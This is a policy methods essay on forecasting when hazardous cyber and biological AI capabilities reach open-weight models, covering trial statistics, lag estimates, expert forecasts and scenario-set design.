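### What a handful of trials can rule out

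If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent trial, the chance that it fails all n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with the failures:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For Kimi K3's 41 failures on Chrome's V8 engine, the formula gives a limit of about 7%. (A two-sided 95% interval, which allows 2.5% for error at each end, would reach 8.6%.)

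Kimi K3 completed a network attack in one of ten runs, which gives a two-sided 95% confidence interval of about 0.3% to 45% for its true success rate. A model with a true rate of 0.3% would succeed at least once in ten runs only about 2.5% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 45% would succeed at most once about as rarely.

The same formula gives the number of consecutive failures an evaluator needs to rule out a given success rate. The costs are based on AISI's estimate of $46 for a full run on a cyber range with GLM-5.2.

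| Success rate to rule out | Consecutive failures needed | Cost with GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | $230 |
| 10% | 29 | $1,334 |
| 5% | 59 | $2,714 |
| 1% | 299 | $13,754 |

The ladder's level C2 requires success in half of attempts, so five failures in a row on a cyber range are enough to show that a model falls short of it. If the attacker can make hundreds of attempts, the evaluator needs hundreds of failures, which is still feasible for a government in cyber. In biology, ruling out B2's minimum of one success in ten would require 29 novices to each spend weeks in a laboratory and all fail.

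These calculations overstate how informative a small sample is if the trials are not independent or do not represent the task in the tier. All 41 flaws were in one component of one browser, so the 7% limit applies only to flaws of that kind, not to those in a neglected office server. If a fault in the agent software had caused every failure, the 41 trials would provide little more evidence than one.

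Repeated runs on a single cyber range have the same weakness. Suppose a model always defeats 60% of small company networks and never defeats the rest. An evaluator who builds one of the networks it can defeat will see ten successes in ten runs, and the lower limit of the standard interval for the true rate will be 69%. More runs on that network would raise this limit further above 60%. Only testing on more networks can correct the error, so a planner should record how many different ranges, programs or laboratory tasks a result covers, as well as the number of attempts.

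### Using the general lag as a proxy

If nobody has tested the hazard at all, a planner can start from the lag on a general index and add an error term for the domain:

hazard lag = general lag + e

Residuals can't be calculated without test scores, so e, measured in months, replaces them here. Cyber has enough data to show how large e can be. For GLM-5.3, e was about +2 to +3. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a cyber lag of six to seven months, while Epoch AI puts the general lag at four. For GLM-5.2, e was −2, based on CAISI's two lags.

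Two models are far too few to estimate a distribution, but they show that the error can change sign from one release to the next. A planner should therefore use a range at least as wide as these differences, and a wider one for a domain with no measurements.

Suppose a regulator of water companies learns that a closed model has just completed a new kind of network attack. Nobody has tested open-weight models on this attack. The companies will finish their repairs in seven months, and she wants to know how likely it is that anyone will be able to download a model with this capability by then.

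With a fixed lag of four months, the answer is certain: the tier is reached in month 4, three months before the repairs are done. But the attack is long, and open-weight models have tended to be further behind on long attacks than on short tasks. She therefore lets e be anything from 0 to 8 months, with every value equally likely. The lag is then uniform between 4 and 12 months, and the probability that the tier is reached by month 7 is:

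(7 − 4) ÷ (12 − 4) = 37.5%

| Months after the frontier | Fixed lag of 4 months | Lag uniform from 4 to 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 0% |
| 7 | 100% | 37.5% |
| 9 | 100% | 62.5% |
| 12 | 100% | 100% |

The expected exposure before the repairs are finished also changes, from three months to just over half a month. The new average combines a 62.5% chance of no exposure with a 37.5% chance of exposure lasting a month and a half on average.

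The 37.5% is only as reliable as the range it is based on. The upper end of 12 months is well above the longest cyber lag in the evaluations of GLM-5.3, which was a little over eight months. The lower end is harder to defend, because e was negative for GLM-5.2. If she lowered it to two months, the probability by month 7 would rise to 50%. She should publish the range with the probability so that others can see how much the range affects it.

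The estimate should change only when someone has collected new evidence. If evaluators test every leading open-weight model properly in month 7 and all of them fail, the lag must be between 7 and 12 months, and the probability that the tier is reached by month 9 falls from 62.5% to 40%. If nobody runs the tests, the probability stays at 62.5%, even if nobody has reported a model reaching the tier.

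The proxy is most misleading when a planner uses it to fill many cells at once. Ten cells filled from the same general lag look like ten separate findings, although they all rest on one estimate. If that lag is wrong for open-weight models as a group, all ten cells will be wrong in the same direction.

### Bounds from successes and failures

A test can show that a model is able to do a task under the test's conditions, but a failure shows only that the model did not succeed with the software, budget and effort used. Engadget reports that AISI presented its Zero Energy results as minimum capabilities and thought the models could probably do more. Better agent software, a larger budget or a person steering the model might have improved the results.

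A planner can express this asymmetry as a pair of dates. The capability arrived no later than the first success and, if the last failed test was thorough enough, no earlier than that failure. Suppose the best closed model failed in January and its successor succeeded in March, while the best open-weight model failed in August and its successor succeeded in November. The lag is then at least five months (March to August) and at most ten (January to November). If the August test was perfunctory, the open-weight model tested then, or an earlier one, may already have had the capability, and the lag has no lower bound.

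The starting date for a lag can easily be wrong. Based on OpenAI's models alone, a frontier model first solved the Zero Energy range between July and September 2026, but another company's model might have solved it earlier. A lag measured from September could therefore be too short.

Readers can misinterpret a one-sided bound by treating the minimum as an estimate and planning for a model that can do only what it has shown, or by assuming that a model that succeeds in a test would also succeed against a real target. Zero Energy was a small network on a single company's premises, with no cloud services, real users or old systems, and AISI considers such a network unusual today. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or escape a capable security team. The bound applies to the network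 that AISI tested, so the tier should state those conditions alongside it.

### Asking experts for a date

When neither tests nor proxies help, a planner can ask experts in the field. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) gives a procedure for cyber and other risks. Experts consider five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. For each, they suppose that a model can complete the task and estimate how this would change a part of the risk, such as the chance that an attack succeeds. They give a best guess and an interval, discuss their reasons, and then estimate again.

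*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) used such a process for ransomware attacks. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the size of the damage, than about probabilities. Their estimates of uplift also depended on the choice of benchmark, rising more steeply with task difficulty on one than on the other. For a diffusion tier, it is therefore better to ask experts for the probability that a named class of actors can do a named task by a given date than for the number of attackers.

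The clearest check on such forecasts is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. They then estimated how that risk would change under various assumptions about AI capabilities and safeguards.

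| Assumption | Median expert's estimate of annual risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with protection against jailbreaks and compulsory screening of DNA orders and customers | 0.4% |

The study also asked when AI would reach these capabilities. The median respondent did not expect a model to match the best virology team until after 2030, according to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. When the institute and SecureBio gave the test to teams of virologists for comparison, they found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the best of five teams by April 2025. The forecast was therefore too late by at least four and a half years. (Beating every individual expert on SecureBio's records is a different threshold,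 which only later models have passed.)

Moving every expert forecast forward by a few years would be a mistake, because experts can also overestimate what AI will do, as they did for the laboratory trial. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 77 people gave a median forecast of 27% success with language models, while the actual rate was 5.2%. Virologists, who knew the work best, were the furthest off with a median of 40%, while superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts, gave a median of 16%. The groups were small, so their ranking is uncertain, but all three medians were too high.

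Experts thus expected written ability to arrive much later than it did, and practical help to novices to be much greater than it was. Dates elicited from experts may therefore be too late for B1 and too early for B2, so no single correction would fix both.

After seeing the results, the same panel's median forecast was that 7% of novices with models would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, rising to 11% in 2030. B2 requires a success rate of at least 10% and at least twice that of the internet-only group. If that group stayed at 6.6%, the threshold would be about 13%, so the median forecast would not reach B2 even by 2030. The forecast also covers updated models in general, so someone who relies on open-weight models might have to wait longer.

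The panel's forecasts became much more alike once its members had seen the results and one another's answers. Parry and colleagues describe this as growing consensus, but such agreement is weak evidence of accuracy because people who see the same numbers can converge on the same mistake. A planner should keep the full spread of individual forecasts, not only the median.

Estimates of harm are even harder to reuse in a scenario set. The first study's 1.5% estimate was conditional on AI matching the virologists, which it had done by April 2025. The later panel was surveyed after that date, but its initial median for a similar outbreak was 0.3%, the same as the first study's baseline. The two panels had different members and used slightly different definitions, but the comparison suggests forecasters do not necessarily raise their estimates when the condition they were asked about comes true.

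Risk estimates also depend on how a survey defines catastrophe and averages its answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts, who on average gave weapons and cyberattacks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even with practical precautions. By comparison, an annual risk of 0.3% adds up to about 1.5% over five years. The paper counted financial losses above $100 billion as catastrophic, included cyberattacks, and reported means, which a few high answers can raise. It describes its figures as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies.

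### When to mark a cell unknown

A planner should mark a cell "unknown" when the evidence fits nearly every level of the ladder. This usually happens when nobody has tested a relevant model on the task or a close substitute, and nobody has checked how well a general index predicts that hazard. A narrower range, such as "C1 probable, C2 not ruled out", is worth recording because it rules out some levels.

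"Not ruled out" should mean that a relevant test left the level open, and "unknown" that there was no such test. Neither means that the capability is absent. A blank cell is risky because readers may take it for the lowest level. Each unknown cell should include the reason, such as confidential results or a saturated test, and the result that would settle the level. A government department may be able to request confidential results, but it will have to pay for a test that nobody has run.

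A planner should mark B3 (developing a threat more dangerous than known ones) as unknown for novices using open-weight models, because no trial has shown that novices can reach even B2 with the best closed models.

AISI warns against filling such cells with its cyber lag of four to seven months, because its analysis includes only cyber tests and so supports no inference about other capabilities. The lag reflects which older closed model GLM-5.2 resembles on those tests. In biology, GLM-5.2 might resemble a much older or newer model, depending on its training data and what its developer filtered out. Even within cyber, its lag was nearly three months longer on a whole network than on short tasks.

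A further obstacle in biology is that a lag has to be added to the date when the frontier reached the level, and nobody has established that date for B2. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab could help find it if it runs hands-on trials and publishes the results. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the lab will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose models the trials would have to include.

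## Choosing and using the variable in a scenario set

A scenario set has room for only a few variables. According to *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026), a workshop produces three to five narratives, which should differ in structure rather than vary one base case. A planner who has written tiers for several hazards therefore cannot simply add them all. She can use one general variable, one variable per hazard, or a general variable with hazard flags. A flag is a note on a scenario recording whether a named class of actors has reached a given level.

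### Which design suits which purpose

The general variable takes the least work to use. Five scenarios can cover all its levels and still differ in other ways, and the planner can assign the levels from published scores. It suits a scenario set about economic adoption, because firms use models for many kinds of work and an average over many tests is a reasonable guide to all of it. The average should cover models that those firms can run, though. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found that some of the ten most downloaded open-weight text models on Hugging Face were about 400 times larger than others, and a small company may never use the largest.

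A general variable also suits scenarios about international competition, where the question is how far one country's developers trail another's across science, industry and defence. In these scenarios, the variable should follow a country's best models, open or closed. Toner argues that export controls on chips are useless for stopping someone from stacking eight processors in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting how many players can build the largest computing clusters. For that second aim, a country's lag behind the frontier is more useful to a planner than a list of hazardous tasks.

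The best argument for one variable per hazard is that different people must respond to each. For cyber, Toner suggests educating infrastructure companies about the attacks they will soon face, building defensive tools with the best available models, and planning for recovery after a major attack. For biology, her suggestions include screening orders for key materials, developing broad-spectrum antivirals, and stockpiling protective equipment. She offers these as sketches, not expert recommendations. Still, they show that a date for one hazard is of little use to the people preparing for the other.

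A body that deals with only one hazard gets this benefit without needing a larger scenario set. A regulator of water companies, for example, can replace the general variable with a cyber ladder. The set grows when it has to serve several bodies, as the GO-Science scenarios do for UK departments.

Flags are a compromise for a shared set of that kind. The general variable still separates the scenarios, and each scenario also carries flags such as "skilled individuals can have a downloaded model take over a small network: yes, from 2028". Flags don't increase the number of scenarios, because each scenario has only one setting for each flag, but this means readers don't see the same world with a flag reversed. If one flag matters a lot, the writer can add a variant of a scenario that changes only that flag. She also has to set the flags from evidence about the hazards, since flags inferred from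 the general tier add no information.

| Purpose | Design | Whose access to track |
|---|---|---|
| Economic adoption | General variable | Firms, using models they can run |
| International competition | General variable, relative to the frontier | A country's developers |
| Cyber defence | Cyber ladder | Skilled individuals and funded groups |
| Biosecurity | Biological ladder | Novices and funded groups |
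| Shared baseline for many departments | General variable with flags | Users of open-weight models, plus a class for each flag |

### What splitting costs

A single diffusion variable with three levels gives three possibilities, while three hazard variables with three levels each give 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. Combined with the other five GO-Science variables at five levels each, the single variable gives 9,375 combinations and the three hazard variables give 84,375. Five scenarios can include every level of the single variable, but at most five of the 27 hazard combinations.

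Many combinations make no sense, and a cross-consistency check removes them. The check comes from morphological analysis, a method that builds scenarios by listing variables, listing the values of each, and examining which values fit together. Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, describes a procedure that comes down to three steps:

1. For each pair of variables, ask whether one directly limits the other. If it does not, skip the pair.
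2. For each pair of levels in the linked variables, judge whether the two can coexist, and record the reason. He uses three grades: possible, possible but doubtful, and impossible.
3. Delete every combination that contains an impossible pair.

The method works because the number of pairs grows much more slowly than the number of combinations as variables are added. Five variables with four levels each have 1,024 combinations but only 160 pairs of levels. Three hazards with three levels each have 27 combinations and 27 pairs, so checking pairs saves work only when the hazards are combined with the set's other variables.

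Suppose a writer combines cyber, biology and chemistry, each at a low, medium or high level, with the pace of frontier progress up to 2030. She judges that slow progress rules out the high level in biology and chemistry, but not in cyber, where closed models are already near it. She also judges that fast progress rules out the low level in cyber if developers keep publishing weights.

| Pace of progress | Combinations before the check | Combinations after it |
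|---|---|---|
| Slow | 27 | 12 |
| Steady | 27 | 27 |
| Fast | 27 | 18 |
| Total | 81 | 57 |

The check removed only 30% of the combinations. Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, reports that the check can reduce a typical set by 90% or even 99%. But his 2015 paper notes that scenario models of the distant future often keep many more combinations, because few developments are easy to exclude with confidence. A diffusion variable probably has the same problem, so a planner shouldn't count on the check to keep the number of combinations manageable after splitting.

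The combination "high in cyber, low in biology" should stay in the set, because it could easily happen if developers train mainly for coding and biology falls behind. Both hazards rise with general ability, but they are linked only through a third variable, the pace of progress, and the check already accounts for that link. Ruling out the combination would add a second constraint for the same link, a mistake Ritchey warns against.

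Logic alone can rule out more combinations when the writer fills in a ladder for several classes of actors. Three cyber levels for four classes give 81 combinations. But each class can have a model do anything that a less-resourced class can, so only the 15 combinations in which no class has a higher level than a better-resourced one are possible. This rule doesn't hold for the biological ladder, which measures uplift, because a model might help novices a great deal and experts hardly at all.

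A set can also pass the check year by year and still describe an impossible history. Abdelwahed and colleagues illustrate this with an oil cartel that imposes an embargo and then splits up. Each event is possible when it happens, but the scenario ends with a divided cartel still enforcing the embargo. A diffusion scenario would make the same error if novices could download a model at level C2 in 2028 but had only C1 in 2030. Either year is plausible alone, but nobody can recall published weights. The writer therefore has to check the whole sequence of events against such rules.

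### Stating how hazards depend on each other

Even if two high levels can coexist, the writer still has to decide how likely they are to do so. In cross-impact analysis, a related technique, experts estimate how likely one event is if another happens. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) suggests that AI developers could use it for particularly important decisions, but calls it very complex. A small version is enough for two or three hazards.

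Suppose the chance of reaching the high level by 2030 is 40% in cyber and 20% in biology. If the two were independent, the chance of both would be 8%. If experts instead think biology has a 40% chance of reaching its high level if cyber does, the chance of both is 16%, and biology's chance if cyber doesn't is about 7%. The scenario set should give all three figures for biology: 20% overall, 40% with high cyber and about 7% without.

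The scenario set should also name the causes behind its figures. Faster general progress and the theft of a leading model's weights both raise every hazard together. Training aimed at code, or the removal of biological data, changes some hazards more than others. Readers who know the causes can revise the figures when one of the causes changes.

Dependence between the hazards matters for planning because the same ministers and emergency staff may have to handle both. Toner is pessimistic about a world that faces several new kinds of misuse within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval. In this example, a planner who treats the hazards as independent would underestimate the probability of such a world by half.

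### Does the finer variable change a decision?

Whether to split the variable depends on the decisions the scenarios inform. The writer can describe two worlds that share a general tier but differ in hazard tier, and ask the decision-maker what they would do in each. If the answers are the same, the finer variable isn't worth using. This also forces the writer to find out who will use the set. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report largely drafted by language models, argues that decision-makers underuse forecasts partly because forecasts don't show how a decision would affect the outcome.

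For a defender, the decision is usually when to start work. The time available is Toner's adaptation buffer, which has two parts:

buffer = warning + lag

Here the warning is the time between a clear forecast of the capability and when the frontier reaches it. The warning is negative if the developer discovers the capability late. If the work takes longer than the buffer, the period of exposure is the difference between the two.

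Suppose a health ministry has two projects. Hospitals need six months to separate their medical devices from the rest of their networks, and the ministry needs twelve months to stockpile protective equipment. Both projects start when a frontier model first shows the relevant capability, so the warning is zero.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| General lag | 4 months | 4 months |
| Cyber lag | 8 months | 3 months |
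| Biological lag | 20 months | 14 months |
| Hospital networks | Ready 2 months early | Exposed for 3 months |
| Protective equipment | Ready 8 months early | Ready 2 months early |

A planner who used only the general lag would expect the hospitals to be two months late and the stockpile eight months late in both worlds, and would be wrong in all four cases. The cyber variable changes the ministry's decision, because the ministry can wait for a demonstration in World A, but in World B the hospitals must start on the basis of a forecast, at least three months before the frontier reaches the capability. The biological variable doesn't change the decision, because the ministry can wait in both worlds. A cyber variable with a biological flag would therefore be enough.

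That conclusion holds only for the lags in the table, and nobody has measured a current lag for biology. If six months were also plausible, the stockpile could be six months late and the biological variable would pass the test too. The writer should run the test at both ends of the range she finds plausible, rather than at two convenient values.

Some decisions don't depend on the tier. If a hospital ought to separate its networks this year in every scenario, it doesn't need the variable to decide. Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given level of diffusion of a given capability, and divide it into measures that avoid harmful use, defend against it, or remedy the damage. For attacks on infrastructure, their examples are better intrusion detection, AI that finds and repairs software flaws, and backup power for hospitals. Backup power is useful after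 a storm as well as a cyberattack, so remedies like this will rarely justify a finer variable. Repairing software flaws is specific to cyber, and its urgency depends on what attackers can already do.

The buffer can be much longer than the lag. In 2025 Toner judged that defenders already had a clear forecast of models that help novices create known pathogens, citing an OpenAI document that described the company's models as "on the cusp" of giving such help. The laboratory trial with novices later found no significant benefit from the models of mid-2025. If the forecast proves right, defenders will have had more than a year's warning before frontier models gained this capability, plus whatever lag follows.

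Readers of a scenario set may also be able to change the lag. Toner supports limited delays to open releases because they lengthen the buffer. A government that can bring about such a delay should not treat the lag as fixed. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how forecasts change under different policies, which here means showing the tier with and without the delay.

### Keeping the tiers up to date

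Infrequent reviews use up the buffer. If a tier can change at any time and reviews are r months apart, readers learn of a change r/2 months late on average. With annual reviews, the average delay is six months, which is longer than a four-month lag. Quarterly reviews would cut it to six weeks. Sarma and colleagues also conclude that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s. Two reviews a year are probably enough for biological tiers, because hands-on trials produce results slowly.

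Some events should trigger a review at once. Commey lists new foreign weights, a large fall in running costs, evidence that users have removed a model's safeguards, and a failure to deploy promised protections. Toner raises the possibility that someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which could raise a tier without any new release.

The definition of each tier should name who decides, and from which source. The decision should not rest with a developer whose models are under review. Naming the source in advance matters because evaluators disagree, as CAISI and Epoch AI did over GLM-5.3's cyber lag. Someone who could choose between them after the fact could pick whichever suited a policy. A complete entry might look like this:

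| Item | Entry for one cyber tier |
|---|---|
| Condition | Skilled individuals reach C2 with downloaded models, version 1 |
| Who decides | Two named officials, advised by an outside evaluator |
| Main source | AISI's results on cyber ranges |
| If AISI publishes nothing within three months of a major release | CAISI, then other independent evaluators |
| Developers' own results | Count only with an independent result |
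| Regular reviews | March, June, September and December |
| Next test | A range with active defenders, chosen now |

The last row is there because the current test will eventually saturate. A model that has passed an absolute threshold will still have passed it, but relative tiers can't be measured once the test no longer separates the leading models. The reviewer should end the relative series at the last date when the test still separated them. Before then, she should run the old and new tests on the same few open and closed models. If the new test ranks them differently, she should start a new series instead of joining the two.

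Rewritten thresholds need version numbers. At the first review after a change, the reviewer should publish the tier under both the old and new wordings. Scenarios already in use should keep the old version until their next edition. The reasons behind the consistency check should also be recorded. Ritchey says people forget them quickly, and users will ask why a combination is allowed as well as why one is missing.

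A change of tier can also make old combinations impossible or new ones plausible, and few organisations can hold another workshop each time. Abdelwahed and colleagues built software that reruns the exercise from updated data. Starting from six countries' relations in January 2021, it generated scenarios ending in each of the three wars that broke out among them over the next five years. The researchers designed it after those wars had begun, so this is weak evidence of foresight. When applied to shipping, it missed the factory stoppages of January 2024. Its main attraction for a diffusion variable is that a writer could recheck the combinations every quarter.

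### Three objections

Hazard tiers can give false precision, because the evidence for many cells is thin and a label such as "B2" looks like a measurement. Ritchey calls this "false resolution" and warns against giving a model more detail than the knowledge behind it supports. But a tier can be defined exactly even when its entry is uncertain. A vague definition only hides the uncertainty, because two readers can agree that diffusion is "high" and mean different things. A general lag isn't necessarily more precise. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 Epoch AI report in which open-weight models trailed by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

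The objection does justify using fewer levels. Ritchey advises merging neighbouring levels if they receive the same judgement against every other variable. A scenario set can combine B2 and B3 if no decision or consistency judgement differs between them, even though evaluators still need both.

The second objection is that publishing the tiers helps attackers, because a table of results shows them which free model to download. Commey cites earlier work by Shevlane and Dafoe on publishing AI research, which considers whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway and whether defenders can use it to deploy a fix. In cyber, both considerations favour publication. Attackers can test an open-weight model themselves within days, but a hospital is unlikely to. Early information also gives defenders time to prepare. Bernardi and colleagues point to two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H,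 which invested in protecting infrastructure before AI tools for finding software flaws had spread.

The case for publication is weaker in biology. A novice may not know which model gives the best help, and most hospitals could do little with that information. The reviewer could publish that "at least one open-weight model" has reached B2, without naming it or describing the test, and share the details with people who screen orders or plan for epidemics. Outsiders could not then check the entry.

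A third group of critics would say that hazard tiers exaggerate the harm of open models because they list the attacks anyone can launch but leave out defensive uses and other benefits. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 to investigate its break-in. Clark, in *Import AI 465*, expects models like Kimi K3 to have many good effects, including a boom in entrepreneurship, as well as unknown harms.

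Commey offers a way to compare the two sides. If a group would find a substitute at a rate of λ per year, publishing the model raises its chance of having the capability after t years by e^(−λt). Using the rates he chose for illustration, the gains after one year are:

| Group | Rate of finding a substitute (λ) | Gain from publication |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 0.95 | 39 percentage points |
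| Defenders | 0.70 | 50 percentage points |
| Casual attackers | Near 0 | Nearly 100 percentage points |

Casual attackers, who have no other route, gain the most, followed by defenders and then sophisticated attackers. The net effect depends on how many casual attackers there are and how much damage they do. When Commey varied thirteen such assumptions, publishing with default safeguards came out best in 44% of cases, a head start for selected defenders in 31%, permanently controlled access in 18%, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 7%. These shares depend heavily on the ranges he chose and are not probabilities.

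The critics are therefore right that a hazard tier doesn't measure net harm. It records what a class of actors can do, and the scenario has to supply the other factors that determine harm. A separate entry for defenders corrects the imbalance if it includes both the date they get access and the date they finish their repairs. In July 2026 the White House announced a clearing house called Gold Eagle, which reports software flaws found with AI to the organisations that need to fix them. Commey notes that the announcement gave no figures for how quickly those organisations make repairs.

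Leaving out defensive use distorts biological tiers less, because most of the defences on Toner's biological list, such as screening orders and stockpiling equipment, do not require a model.
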